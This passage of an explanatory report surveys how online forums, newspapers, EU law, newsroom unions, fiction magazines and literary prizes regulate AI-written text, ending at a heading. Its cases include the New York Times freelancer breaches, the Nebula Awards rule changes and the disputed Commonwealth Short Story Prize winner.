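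The moderators mainly want a post to be testimony, meaning that it tells readers what its author believes. If a reader asks why the author is so confident about a claim, it is a bad answer to say that the LLM wrote it and the author isn't confident at all. Checking the facts wouldn't solve this, since a claim can be true without the author having any view on it. Putting LLM text in a labelled block avoids the problem, because nobody will mistake it for the author's testimony.

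It is hard to decide how much editing is substantial. The researcher Neel Nanda often dictates a rough draft, has Gemini rework it using samples of his past writing, and then edits the result. He asked whether he would have to put whole posts in a block. Oliver Habryka, one of the administrators, replied that transcription followed by light editing was fine. He put the limit somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row. He also said that none of the four posts Nanda had linked read to him as AI writing, and another moderator noted that they all scored zero on the site's detector.

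One user complained that a vague rule mostly restrains scrupulous writers, while others risk breaking it. The EA (effective altruism) Forum, where people discuss how best to do good, had a similar problem with its first policy, which asked authors to state at the top of a post that they had used LLM-generated text. Some people who had used AI only for research, or not at all, added disclosures they didn't need. Others posted low-effort AI text beneath a statement that they had substantially edited and endorsed it. Readers could therefore learn little about a post from its disclosure.

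On 3 July 2026 the forum dropped manual disclosure and began labelling new posts according to their score on Pangram, the detector that Substack later offered to its readers. Unlike Substack's scan, this one runs on every post without a reader asking for it. There are four bands:

- no label
- "Partly AI-written"
- "Mostly AI-written"
- "~Entirely AI Written"

The moderators had already been using Pangram internally and found it "remarkably accurate", but they chose broad bands to avoid relying on exact scores. They also set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text would get no label. Authors can see the label by saving a draft and ask the moderators to review it if they disagree.

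This saves moderators from judging what each author means by "substantially edited", but the label, like Substack's scan, depends only on wording. One commenter on the policy argued that wording was the wrong thing to measure, since an author can repeat an LLM's faulty research in her own words and get no label, but may get one for letting an LLM phrase claims she has checked. Another replied that he wanted to know when he was talking to a person, because readers can judge research and vote bad posts down but can't tell whose words they are reading.

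## What do newspapers and news magazines require?

Editors at newspapers and news magazines can stop AI-generated text before it is published. Most of the outlets described here don't let AI draft articles. They differ more on AI editing, what they tell readers, and whether freelancers may use AI in the same ways as staff. CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) says news organisations "are left to decide on their own rules". Since August 2026, however, an EU law has required labels on some AI text.

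### Who may use AI, and for what

Ars Technica's AI policy is among the clearest. People write all of the technology site's reporting, analysis and commentary. The site publishes AI output only when that output is the subject of an article, and then sets it apart visually and discloses it nearby. AI tools may check grammar, suggest changes of style and comment on structure, but only a person may make the changes. This means the writer at least looks at each change, some of which she could easily miss if she pasted in a rewritten draft.

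The *AI Policy* of The Open Notebook, a magazine about science journalism, bans anything generated or edited by AI, including pitches, headlines and image captions. Contributors may still use AI tools to transcribe interviews and check grammar.

The New York Times is strictest with its freelancers. *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I* (Pugliese) reprints a May 2026 email in which the paper's standards editor, Susan Wessling, tells them not to submit anything that a generative AI tool produced, modified or enhanced, or anything they have entered into one. *New York Times Issues Stern Warning to Its Freelance Writers* (Harrison Dupré) quotes the full policy, which forbids using such tools to "create, draft, guide, clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase" their writing. Freelancers may use the tools to brainstorm at a "high level" if they don't enter their material, and the Times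 can give them written permission to use the tools when reporting on AI tools.

The ban on entering material goes further than any rule about wording. Suppose a freelancer pastes a finished article into Claude, asks whether the argument is clear and changes nothing. Every word is still hers, but she has broken the rule. The reason is probably confidentiality or copyright, since concern for readers can't explain a ban that applies even when the text stays the same, and the email also forbids entering other copyrighted material. The policy covers AI search products too, including Google's AI Overviews. A freelancer can avoid relying on these summaries, but she will probably still see them because Google puts them above its search results.

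The Times told Harrison Dupré that its staff have separate guidelines and a set of approved tools. Semafor's *New York Times goes all-in on internal AI tools* (2025) first reported the staff rules and an internal AI tool called Echo. According to eWeek's *The Gray Lady On the Cutting Edge*, those rules barred journalists from using AI to draft or "significantly revise" an article but let them use it for news quizzes and social media copy. This seems to leave room for light AI editing, which the paper forbids for freelancers. Wessling says in an email that readers don't distinguish between the two groups, which is a reason to hold both to the same standard. The better argument for treating them differently is that the Times can train its staff and choose their tools but has little idea what freelancers do at home.

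The Associated Press (AP), a news agency that supplies articles to other outlets, allows more. Barrett wrote in *Standards around generative AI* (2023) that AP did not see AI as replacing journalists in any way. AP later began experimenting with AI translations of its English stories into Spanish, which its translation staff edited before sending them to customers, according to America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*. By July 2026 AP journalists could also use AI for early research, transcription and document summaries, and for help with grammar, headlines and story summaries, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). A journalist must review everything the AI produces, and AI may not replace original reporting, fact-checking or the verification of sources. AP therefore allows some AI-generated text to reach readers in headlines,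 summaries and translations, but not as original reporting. White's roundup *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI* (2026) lists an AP announcement of updated standards in October, so some of these details may have changed.

The Guardian relies on permission from senior editors. In March 2026 it amended its rulebook for journalists, *GNM editorial code of practice* (2026), to cover generative AI. Creative Brands' *The Guardian Updates Editorial Code to Define Clear Rules for Generative AI* (2026) reports that the code now requires human oversight, openness with readers and a senior editor's approval for any significant use. *The Guardian updates its AI policies around training, trust and in-house tools* adds that staff must complete AI training and that the paper is building its own tools. The approval rule means that journalists disclose significant uses to an editor in advance, and the editor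 can make a sensible decision about uses that nobody foresaw when writing the code. But journalists have to judge for themselves what is significant enough to ask about, as authors do at Stanford Law Review.

Some outlets accept AI text if they check it thoroughly. The Texas Tribune says it will not publish any without a "rigorous verification and editing process", according to OpenNews, which advises newsrooms on writing AI policies. *MIT Technology Review* promises that its writers don't use generative AI to draft any part of an article.

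The Philadelphia Inquirer's AI policy also covers articles from other news organisations. The Inquirer edits and vets its own AI-supported stories, expects the organisations whose work it publishes to have compatible principles, and reviews their policies and practice from time to time. Newspapers print many articles they didn't commission, and an editor who receives a finished article may well assume that somebody else has checked it. But reading a supplier's policy won't show whether the supplier's writers follow it.

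Outlets agree most closely about responsibility for errors. The Times wrote in its 2024 principles, which InPublishing reproduces, "We are always responsible for what we report, however the report is created." AP holds its journalists accountable for accuracy and fairness. In Britain, IPSO's *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* tells publishers to act swiftly on inaccuracies, whether or not AI caused them. IPSO regulates most of the country's national and regional newspapers. The Guardian is not a member, but it bases its own code on the one IPSO enforces.

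### What readers learn, and Apple's rule

The Guardian and the investigative outlet ProPublica are among those that say they will label any AI-generated or AI-assisted content, OpenNews reports. Taken literally, these policies would require a label even on an article for which AI only transcribed an interview, and readers would learn very little from a label used so broadly. The Times wants articles to explain how the paper used AI and tried to reduce the risk of bias or inaccuracy.

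Apple News, an app that carries articles from many publishers, has a narrower rule. Apple tells publishers to label articles that AI generated or helped to produce, using the byline or a co-byline, and to mark them as AI-generated in its publishing software. It also encourages them to explain how they used AI. But if a journalist composed the article and vetted all the information in it, publishers need not mention AI, even if it helped with ideas, headlines, research, editing or reporting.

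The exemption therefore depends on what "composed" means, which Apple doesn't define. If a journalist writes 600 words and an LLM rephrases most of the sentences, a publisher could plausibly say that a journalist composed the article and AI edited it.

Publishers also apply the labels themselves. Apple may suspend a channel that uses AI to mislead readers, but it would first have to detect the deception. It holds publishers responsible for the accuracy of everything in their channels, including articles from third parties.

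### Two breaches at The New York Times

On 6 January 2026 the New York Times published a review of Jean-Baptiste Andrea's novel *Watching Over Her* by Alex Preston, a novelist who had written for the paper since 2021. In late March a reader pointed out that the review resembled one in the Guardian from the previous August. When the Times asked Preston about this, he admitted using an AI tool and failing to notice that it had added material from the Guardian. The Times told the Guardian, attached an editors' note linking to the earlier review and stopped commissioning him, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use* (2026). Preston said he had not used AI in his other reviews or his books.

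A Times spokesperson called reliance on AI and the unattributed use of another writer's work "a serious violation" for both staff and freelancers. The Times described its May email to freelancers as a periodic reminder, so the freelancer policy, or a similar one, probably applied in January as well.

The paper said the tool had helped Preston draft the review. Preston says he wrote the draft himself and then used an AI editing tool on it "improperly". IBTimes UK's *The New York Times Drops Freelancer After AI-Generated Book Review Copies Guardian* (2026) quotes his statement that he failed to remove overlapping language "that the AI dropped in". If he is right, the case is a strong argument for restricting AI editing as well as drafting, because a tool he asked to improve his prose added somebody else's. Ars Technica's rule might have prevented this, since he would have had to make each change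 himself. A rule that only requires someone to review the result would have depended on Preston and his editors to catch the overlap, and they all missed it.

Almost three months passed before a reader raised the problem, and that reader had noticed copying, not AI. If the tool had added original sentences, the review would probably still be online without a note. Cases that become public this way are a poor guide to how often writers break the rules.

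The second breach involved a member of staff. On 15 April the Times published an article under the byline of its Canada bureau chief about how Prime Minister Mark Carney had built alliances across parties. The article attributed to the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, a remark he had never made. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. The Times corrected the article weeks later. In the part of the correction that Harrison Dupré quotes, the paper says that it had "learned" of the error, without explaining how, and that the reporter should have checked the tool's output.

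So the Times blamed the reporter for not checking the quotation, rather than for using AI. This fits its principles, which require journalists to vet factual information before using generative AI with it and editors to review the result. Reporters have always had to check quotations against a recording or transcript. But the Times seems to have treated the invented quotation more leniently, at least in public, than a few borrowed phrases in a book review, though the quotation is arguably worse for readers. Ars Technica fired a writer over a similar error in March.

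### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Newsroom policies are voluntary, but Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act imposes a legal duty. Anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or manipulate text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that AI produced or altered it. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A recent amendment gives AI companies until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to the output of systems that were already on the market, but it didn't postpone publishers' duty to disclose.

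Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a text is published if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it, even behind a paywall. A chatbot's news summary that only one user sees doesn't count. "Matters of public interest" include politics, health, consumer safety and any cultural development that people might debate. Novels and most advertising fall outside this category. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

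The duty falls on the outlet, and the Commission doesn't treat journalists who work under its instructions as separately responsible. The outlet also remains responsible for freelancers who use the AI on its behalf and under its control. That describes a freelancer whose editor has told them to use a particular tool better than it describes Preston, who used one without the paper's knowledge. Newspapers outside the EU have the same duty if they foresee that people there will read the text, as most large English-language papers must. A company that only distributes other people's articles doesn't have this duty, so in most cases it won't apply to Apple News or Substack.

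National authorities enforce the rule, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. They can fine an offending company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

### How much the exemption leaves to publishers

A publisher doesn't have to label AI text if someone has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper normally meets the second condition because an editor or company is legally responsible for what it prints. The newspaper must also make the responsible party's identity and contact details easy to find.

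To meet the first condition, according to the Commission, a reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance of the text, including its facts. An editor must be able to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Correcting the grammar or having a second AI check the first one's work is not enough. A publisher also can't claim the exemption just because it has an editorial policy.

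One of the Commission's examples is a newspaper website's AI-generated summary of an article about a town council's decision. The summary needs a label if it goes online automatically, but not if an editor properly checks and approves it. If the website then has an LLM rewrite the approved summary for its phone app, the newspaper loses the exemption for that version, because AI made a substantive change after the editor approved it.

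The exemption doesn't limit how much of the text AI may write. A newspaper could have an LLM draft all its political coverage, check each article itself, and not tell readers. Apple would require a label on those articles because its exemption applies only if a journalist both wrote and vetted the text. The Guardian's promise to label AI content is also stricter than the law.

Publishers also have considerable freedom in how they check text. The EU's voluntary code of practice on labelling, written by independent experts, lets media companies that sign it claim the exemption by applying their existing editorial procedures (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). For text that does need a label, the European Commission offers an optional EU icon.

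The exemption is reasonable if the aim is to prevent misinformation, since a checked article is probably safer than an unchecked one, whoever drafted it. It also gives publishers a reason to pay for checking. But the Commission says the transparency rules are also meant to let people recognise AI content. The exemption considerably weakens that second aim, because readers who want to know whether a person wrote an article still depend on the newspaper's own policy.

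The law will also be hard to enforce. An authority would have to show that AI produced a text, then investigate whether anyone really reviewed it, and the publisher holds most of the evidence for both. For example, editors presumably read the Poilievre article but missed the false quotation, and an outsider can't tell whether they made an honest mistake or barely checked it. The law will be easiest to apply to websites that post AI articles with obvious errors and no named editor.

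People who publish their own work may also qualify for the exemption, because one person can hold editorial responsibility. The Commission says that a self-published, AI-generated book on climate change needs a label if no competent person reviewed it. This implies that a climate scientist could have an LLM write her newsletter, check it carefully and publish it without a label.

### Union contracts

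In some American newsrooms, a union contract limits what the publisher may do with AI. The best-documented case is at Politico, a political news company owned by the German publisher Axel Springer. Politico's journalists ratified their first contract in 2024. Its AI clause requires management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing any AI tool that would materially affect people's duties or could lead to layoffs. AI used in newsgathering must have human oversight and comply with Politico's ethical standards.

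The union filed grievances over two products in August 2024. One, Live Summaries, posted AI text about the Democratic convention, and later the vice-presidential debate, prominently on Politico's homepage. The other let paying subscribers generate 500-word policy reports that cited journalists' bylined work. No editor reviewed either product's output. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract by launching both without notice, bargaining or human oversight, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). He found that Politico had left factual errors in the summaries uncorrected and that the reports contained "glaring errors". NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026) announced that the company had agreed in May 2026 to shut down the report tool and not to bring back the summaries.

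The union was a party to the dispute and had reason to present the ruling as a triumph. Still, the outcome shows that a contract can require more than the EU's labelling rule. Article 50 lets a publisher post unreviewed AI summaries if it labels them. A label would not have satisfied Politico's contract, which required notice to staff and oversight by an editor. Better models would have made fewer of the errors the arbitrator described, but Politico would still have had to meet both requirements.

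Other unions are still negotiating. At The Seattle Times, management has agreed that AI won't interview sources or write stories. Staff still picketed the paper on 30 September 2026 because the offer didn't protect copy editors, photographers and others from replacement (Kaste, 2026, *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI*). Journalists at The New York Times planned a protest outside the paper's 175th anniversary gala that month, partly over AI protections (Katz, 2026, *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala*). Employees of The Philadelphia Inquirer have approved a three-year contract with new limits on the paper's use of AI (Editor & Publisher, *Philadelphia Inquirer employees approve new contract with AI guardrails*).

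The Seattle dispute shows that a rule about authorship does not protect copy editors. A newspaper can keep its promise that people write every story while giving the copy-editing to an LLM, and Apple's rule would not require it to tell readers. The copy editor would still lose her job, and the newspaper would have one fewer person who might catch a false quotation.

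## What do fiction magazines and literary prizes accept?

Fiction magazines open to unsolicited stories were among the first publications to receive AI-generated text in bulk. *Clarkesworld*, an American science fiction and fantasy magazine, closed to submissions on 20 February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then, its editor, Neil Clarke, had received about 700 stories that month that he considered genuine and 500 that he considered machine-written, five times as many as in all of January. He blamed websites and videos that promoted ChatGPT as a quick way to earn money. The machine-written stories were bad and easy to reject, but he still had to open them.

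The magazine reopened in March. It refuses any story written, developed or assisted by an LLM, and may ban people who submit one. Clarke won't explain how he recognises such stories, because that would help people avoid detection. Read literally, the rule covers a writer who asked ChatGPT for a list of surnames, though he probably couldn't detect that.

The Brooklyn Caribbean Literary Festival's short story contest has a more detailed ban. Entrants may not use an LLM to generate, edit, revise or summarise their text, or to "otherwise assist" them with it, according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026). The ban explicitly covers editing, and the phrase "otherwise assist" makes it about as broad as *Clarkesworld*'s. The article calls the ban a bit idealistic now that even web searches involve AI.

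A magazine editor who suspects a story was written with AI can reject it. Prize organisers have a harder job, because they may have announced a winner before anyone raises a doubt.

### The Nebula Awards change their rules twice in a day

The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA) has given the Nebula Awards since 1965. Its members nominate works, and the six with the most nominations in each category normally go on the final ballot. On 19 December 2025, when nominations were already coming in, SFWA's president, Kate Ristau, used *On the Nebula Awards Rules for Our Current Nominations Cycle* (2025) to announce new rules on LLMs. Works "wholly written" with an LLM were ineligible. Writers who had used one at any point had to say so when they accepted a nomination, and SFWA would describe the use on the ballot so that members could decide for themselves. The vice president,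 Anthony Eichenlaub, gave "Trust the voters" as a summary of much of the thinking behind that year's rules.

Many SFWA members were furious. Sanford (2025), in *SFWA changes Nebula Award rules to allow partial LLM usage*, pointed out that someone could have an LLM write a whole story, then change a few words and claim that it was no longer "wholly" AI-written. The author would still have had to disclose this, and probably few Nebula voters would have chosen the story. Sanford's better objection, which disclosure doesn't answer, was that a ballot has few places, so a partly LLM-written finalist would displace a human-written story even if it then received no votes.

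He predicted that SFWA would back down, and it did so minutes after he published. The board had held two votes, and the replacement text in *AMENDED RULES for the Nebula Awards* (Ristau, 2025) excluded works written "either wholly or partially" by an LLM. Writers still had to disclose any LLM use during the writing process, but SFWA would now disqualify the work instead of informing the voters.

On 22 December the SFWA board apologised for the "distress and distrust" it had caused. It said it had wanted to tell voters about the many ways LLMs now influence writing. It kept the ban and asked members to describe what they were seeing.

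The timing was awkward because, under SFWA's *Complete Nebula Awards® Rules*, the board tries not to change the rules during nominations, though it may sometimes have to. The new rule also applied to works published in 2025, and many writers must have finished theirs long before the change. A novelist who asked ChatGPT a research question in 2024 could not have known that doing so might disqualify her book from the Nebulas.

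### Does a search engine count?

The replacement text disqualifies a work if LLMs were used "at any point during the writing process". The rules don't define "used" or "writing process", and in ordinary cases whether a work is eligible depends on what both terms mean.

Bernoff, in *Moral panic over AI at the Nebula Awards*, thinks anyone who uses Grammarly is now officially ineligible for the awards because the program is built on AI. That is probably right if an LLM produced the correction. An old-fashioned spell-checker doesn't use an LLM, so it should be safe. But a writer who accepts a comma from a modern grammar checker can't easily tell whether an LLM suggested it. Christianity Today dealt with this by naming the programs its writers may not use, and SFWA could do the same.

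Whether using a search engine counts as using an LLM is less clear. Bernoff imagines a novelist who wants to know when the microprocessor was invented. Google shows her an AI summary, and she follows its links to historical pages and takes her facts from those. She has used an LLM in the ordinary sense, but SFWA could reasonably decide that looking up a date isn't part of writing. Someone who scrolls past the summary hasn't really used it.

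In another of his examples, a writer asks Claude to find her mannerisms, such as ending every scene with a similar ominous remark, and then rewrites those endings herself. This time the rule clearly applies, even though every word is hers, because revising is part of writing. One of Bernoff's readers objected that a text search would do the job without AI, but the writer would have to know about the habit before she could search for it.

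The hardest example is a writer who avoids AI completely but accepts some suggestions that her editor used AI to come up with. The rule refers to works that used LLMs, not to authors who did, so the story seems to be ineligible even if she never learns that her editor used one.

The Nebula Awards Commissioner interprets the rules. Writers can appeal to a committee of three and then to the board, so the final ruling may well follow common sense rather than the literal wording. But a writer has to decide what to disclose before anyone has ruled on her case, and she could lose the nomination by disclosing too much.

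Friedman (2025), who reports on the publishing industry, calls this kind of rule "punitive transparency". It invites writers to lie if they think they won't be caught. She quotes Kevin McLaughlin, the president of the novelists' association NINC, who called the rule "purely performative" because an author only has to deny using AI to stay on the ballot.

McLaughlin exaggerates a little. Some writers will tell the truth, and those who lie risk a much worse scandal if they're caught. But he and Friedman are right that the result can be unfair, because a scrupulous writer who mentions Grammarly could lose her place while someone who had ChatGPT draft the story and denies it keeps theirs. Erin Underwood, a writer whose open letter to SFWA drew nearly 150 comments, wanted the association to separate uses that shouldn't affect eligibility from those that should decide it. That wouldn't catch liars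 either, but writers would no longer be punished for admitting to trivial uses.

### Asterisks on the 2026 ballot

When SFWA (2026) announced the finalists on 15 March, six had an asterisk. One was the game *Hollow Knight: Silksong*, and the others were film and television scripts, including *Sinners* and *KPop Demon Hunters*. The asterisk meant that SFWA was still waiting for the writers to accept the nomination and answer its question about LLMs, not that they had used AI. None of the novels or stories had one, so their authors had presumably replied.

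Voting opened the same day. SFWA's *Nebula Awards Nominees and Winners*, which also lists the result, still has an asterisk beside *Silksong*. Either its writers never answered or nobody removed the asterisk. Writers must disclose LLM use when they accept a nomination, so a studio that ignores SFWA's messages can apparently stay on the ballot without disclosing whether it used LLMs.

The award for game writing went to *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*. The Indie Game Awards had already stripped the game of Indie Game of the Year and Debut Game over AI in December 2025, according to BANG Premier's *Clair Obscur* (2025). A studio representative had told the organisers that the studio used no generative AI in production, but earlier remarks by its co-founder about limited experiments with AI tools then resurfaced.

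The two decisions are compatible because the Indie Game Awards objected to generative AI anywhere in the game's development, while the Nebula rule covers the use of LLMs in writing. A studio that tried out AI images but wrote its own script would break the Indie Game Awards rule and comply with the Nebula rule.

### A Commonwealth prizewinner under suspicion

The largest dispute so far concerns the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, which the Commonwealth Foundation gives for unpublished fiction of 2,000 to 5,000 words. The judges choose five regional winners, then select the overall winner from among them. A regional winner receives about $3,350 and the overall winner about $6,700. The British literary magazine *Granta* had published the regional winners online since 2012.

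The Foundation received 7,806 entries for the 2026 prize, the second-highest number in its history. On 13 May it named Jamir Nazir, a writer from Trinidad, the winner for the Caribbean. His story, "The Serpent in the Grove", is about a poor farmer who becomes obsessed with a young woman from the village rum shop and plans to kill his wife by tricking her into falling down a well.

Five days later, Nabeel Qureshi, a writer on AI, posted on X that ChatGPT had written the story. He pointed to its many "Not X, not Y, but Z" sentences and to things that "hum". Another user ran it through Pangram, the detector that Substack and the EA Forum later adopted, and got a score of 100% AI. Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who studies AI, reported the same score on Bluesky and called the affair a Turing test of sorts. Literary Hub's *A prize-winning story published in Granta was (very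 likely) written by AI* added that Nazir liked lists of three, praised generative AI on LinkedIn and seemed to have published little besides a self-published book of poems.

Those last points are weak evidence. Writers grouped things in threes long before chatbots, many people who praise AI write their own fiction, and the prize is meant to find unknown writers.

Pangram (2026) then scanned the regional winners going back to 2012. It flagged three of the five from 2026 and one from 2025, that year's overall winner, whose story scored 88%. The company sells AI detection and gained a lot of publicity from the case, so it has a stake in the result. Still, the pattern over time matters more than any single score. If the detector were mistaking the prize's favourite style for AI, it should also have flagged some winners from before ChatGPT, and Pangram reports none.

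The prize judges also came under suspicion. According to Global Voices, WIRED reported that Pangram had rated the Caribbean judge's published praise of the story as "AI-assisted". Even if that rating was correct, it is not evidence of who wrote the story.

### What Nazir said

Nazir has always maintained that the story is his own work. On LinkedIn he called AI detectors "completely unreliable" when they evaluate highly polished human prose, and said that an algorithm should not decide what a person is capable of writing. Pangram's error rates would show whether it is as unreliable as he says, but he is right that a score alone can't show how he wrote this story.

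Nazir told *The Observer* that chronic health conditions prevent him from sitting and typing at a desk for long. He dictates with speech-to-text software and edits very little on a keyboard. In the Foundation's film about the winners, he said that he writes on his phone, where he sees only a few lines at a time, and refines each line before going on to the next (Repeating Islands, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, 2026). He said the story went through six or seven drafts.

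This could explain some of what readers disliked. Someone who polishes one line at a time on a small screen might well produce striking sentences that don't quite make sense together. It could also explain the dashes. Global Voices' writer counted about 28 in 3,385 words, and noted that Caribbean people often speak in long, winding trails of thought.

But his account doesn't identify the software he used. RealClearBooks' *Don't Sleep on Readers* (2026) asks whether he dictated into an LLM, or whether an AI feature "cleaned up" his words afterwards. Some dictation tools do more than transcribe. If one of them rephrased his sentences, he could sincerely believe that he wrote the story while a detector correctly found an LLM's wording in it. This is speculation, but it would reconcile the two sides better than most explanations people offered at the time.

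In the Commonwealth Foundation's *Revisit the 2026 prize*, Nazir also traces the story to his childhood, when he walked to school past rum shops where cane workers gathered and sensed how families suffered from alcohol. These memories are a plausible source for the plot, though a writer can also have an LLM write a text based on his own memories.

### Caribbean and African critics

Kevin Jared Hosein, a Trinidadian novelist who won the regional prize in 2015, was angry that the Foundation kept supporting Nazir. He told Global Voices that the story's metaphors served neither the characters nor the narrative, and that it never stayed with one moment long enough to build tension. He had noticed the same drifting in other AI stories. He also said that Nazir had admitted to altering his author photograph with AI, and asked why someone willing to do that would stop there. Readers can check his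 criticism of the prose against the story itself. The photograph is weaker evidence, because many people would use AI to improve a portrait but never to write for them.

The Jamaican novelist Marlon James, a Booker Prize winner, thought AI was beside the point. He was amazed that a story with the line "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink" could win an international competition. A bad simile doesn't show whether a person or AI wrote the story, but it raises a question about the judging.

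Jarrel de Matas, who teaches health humanities at the University of Texas Medical Branch, was more cautious. He thought parts of the story read as AI-generated but that this would be hard to prove. He would let writers use AI for grammar, outlining and research if they disclosed it, but he objects to asking it for ideas because that gives it some authority over the creative process. He also thought the prize was not transparent enough about its judging.

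In Geeska's *How to read postcolonial writing* (2026), Lina Abushouk instead blamed literary taste, arguing that metropolitan readers expect writing from the global South to be opaque and excessive. An LLM reproduces what such fiction has usually looked like, so in her view its success with the judges shows how fixed those expectations have become. She thought it was worse that some of the judges came from the South themselves, because that would mean the same assumptions had taken hold there too.

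ML Kejera, a Gambian writer on the 2020 shortlist, worried that his own story had got there by following a formula, so he reread every winner since 2012. In *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, Kejera (2026) reports that most were literary fiction with little plot and characters who stop to reflect, and that they tended to make their point within two paragraphs. He put this down partly to the first readers, often volunteers, who have to get through hundreds of stories quickly. But the winners also included magical realism, a dystopia and a story told backwards, and he concluded that nobody could call them formulaic.

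Kejera's evidence is better, since he went back and read the stories. His finding suggests that people used one doubtful story to dismiss a great many good ones. It doesn't clear Nazir, and Kejera accepts that the suspicion was at least plausible.

### Granta asks Claude

*Granta*'s publisher, Sigrid Rausing, responded within days that the magazine's editors had no say in choosing the winners or the jury (Rausing, 2026). *Granta* had shown the story to Claude and asked whether it was AI-generated. Claude concluded that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". It added that a few passages, including a morning greeting and a paragraph about an acre of land, were too oddly specific for a typical model, and that any human core was probably in those passages.

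This was a strange way to investigate, because Claude is a general-purpose chatbot that can produce a confident, detailed reading of a text without any reliable way to tell who wrote it. Rausing's statement did not mention any test of how Claude would judge the other winners or a story from 2012. She did note the irony of using AI to detect AI, warn that the accusations might reflect AI bias, and say that perhaps nobody would ever know. *Granta* would keep the stories on its website until the Foundation reached a definite conclusion.

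The Foundation at first trusted its writers. Its director-general, Razmi Farook, said contestants had confirmed that they did not use AI, according to RealClearBooks' *Did AI Write a Prize-Winning Story?* (2026). In a statement on 19 May, the Foundation added that until there was a reliable AI detector suitable for unpublished fiction, it "must operate on the principle of trust".

Unpublished's *The Real Scandal Isn’t That AI Wrote a Prize-Winning Story* calls this an excuse. The critic argues that a literary institution already has the tools it needs in close reading, comparison and the willingness to take a stand. Those tools are enough to decide whether a story deserves a prize, but they are much less useful for deciding who wrote it. At least seven people had already read this story and liked it.

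### The Foundation's review

The Foundation investigated for a month and announced on 22 June that it was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". According to *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026), the Foundation had talked to all five regional winners in detail about how they worked, consulted the judges, and examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents.

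The Foundation used no AI detectors. Farook said that their results can't be conclusive and that the Foundation was concerned about artistic ownership and consent over unpublished work. The second reason is a good one for not scanning 7,806 manuscripts, but it hardly applies to five stories that *Granta* had already put online and Pangram had already scanned without asking the authors. The Foundation could have scanned those stories and treated the scores as one piece of evidence among several, especially since Farook accepts that such tools can be useful indicators.

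Drafts and timestamps are usually better evidence than a score, though people can fake them. In this case, the public has only the Foundation's conclusion. Farook did not describe what Nazir's drafts looked like, how far back they went or what he had dictated them into. The Foundation also had an interest in the outcome, because a finding against three of its five winners would have discredited its judges and perhaps the prize.

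Nazir won the overall prize on 30 June. Louise Doughty, who chaired the judges, called his story "original, poetic and deeply moving". By then *Granta* had ended the partnership. Farook said the Foundation respected the magazine's decision but remained confident in its judges and its review.

Nobody has shown publicly that an LLM wrote any of "The Serpent in the Grove". The case against Nazir rests on a detector's score and the impressions of experienced readers, which together are a good reason to ask questions. The Foundation asked them and accepted his answers, but outsiders can't tell whether it should have. James O'Sullivan, a scholar who uses computers to study literary style, saw several warning signs in the story but still objected to how the accusation spread. He doesn't want AI text to win prizes, but he thinks a detector screenshot and a Bluesky post shouldn't be enough to publicly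 name someone as a fraud.

The Foundation has since conceded that its process needs work, and has postponed the opening of the 2027 prize to January so that it can review its entry rules and guidelines (Commonwealth Foundation, *Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, 2026). It would help if the Foundation defined what entrants are promising when they say they used no AI, and asked them in advance to keep their drafts. A writer who deletes old versions as she goes has done nothing wrong, but would have little to show if the Foundation reviewed how she wrote her story.

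### Other prizes in 2026

Similar accusations followed at other competitions. *Letter from a Reader 7.7.26* (Harayda, 2026) reports that *Harper's Bazaar* UK published the winner of its annual short story contest, which had a prize of two nights at a hotel, in June. Readers soon noted that Pangram had flagged the story as 100% AI-generated.

On 6 October, the Caine Prize for African Writing went to the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza for "The Blue Fighter", a story that *The Shallow Tales Review* had published, as Brittle Paper's *BP Interview Exclusive* (2026) recounts. *The Atlantic* then published allegations that he had used AI. Kejera writes that the allegations again rested largely on Pangram, and that the supporting evidence was the story's use of stereotypes about African life that are common among outsiders. The stereotypes are weak evidence, because human writers use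 them too.

The organisers confirmed Kundizeza as the winner on 11 November after their review found "no evidence" that he used generative AI, according to Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner After AI Review* (2026). The Commonwealth Foundation went further, concluding that its winners had not used AI. The Caine Prize's conclusion is easier to defend, because a review can find no evidence of AI use and still be unable to rule it out.

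The French novelist Philippe Jaenada admitted using AI a day after he won the Prix Goncourt in November, and Brittle Paper reports that this raised questions about double standards. How serious the admission is depends on what he used AI for. Under the Nebula rule, any use during the writing process would have disqualified his book, but De Matas would not have objected to research or an outline if Jaenada had disclosed it before the jury voted.

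## What do book publishers and booksellers require, and when do they cancel?

Book publishers mostly rely on authors' promise that the manuscript is their own original work, which was in contracts long before ChatGPT. Few of the largest publishers have written detailed AI rules for authors. Still, in 2026 publishers and literary agents dropped several novels over suspected AI use, including one that had just sold for more than $2 million. Some said they had found AI in the book, while others said only that they could no longer be sure how the author had written it.

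### What authors promise

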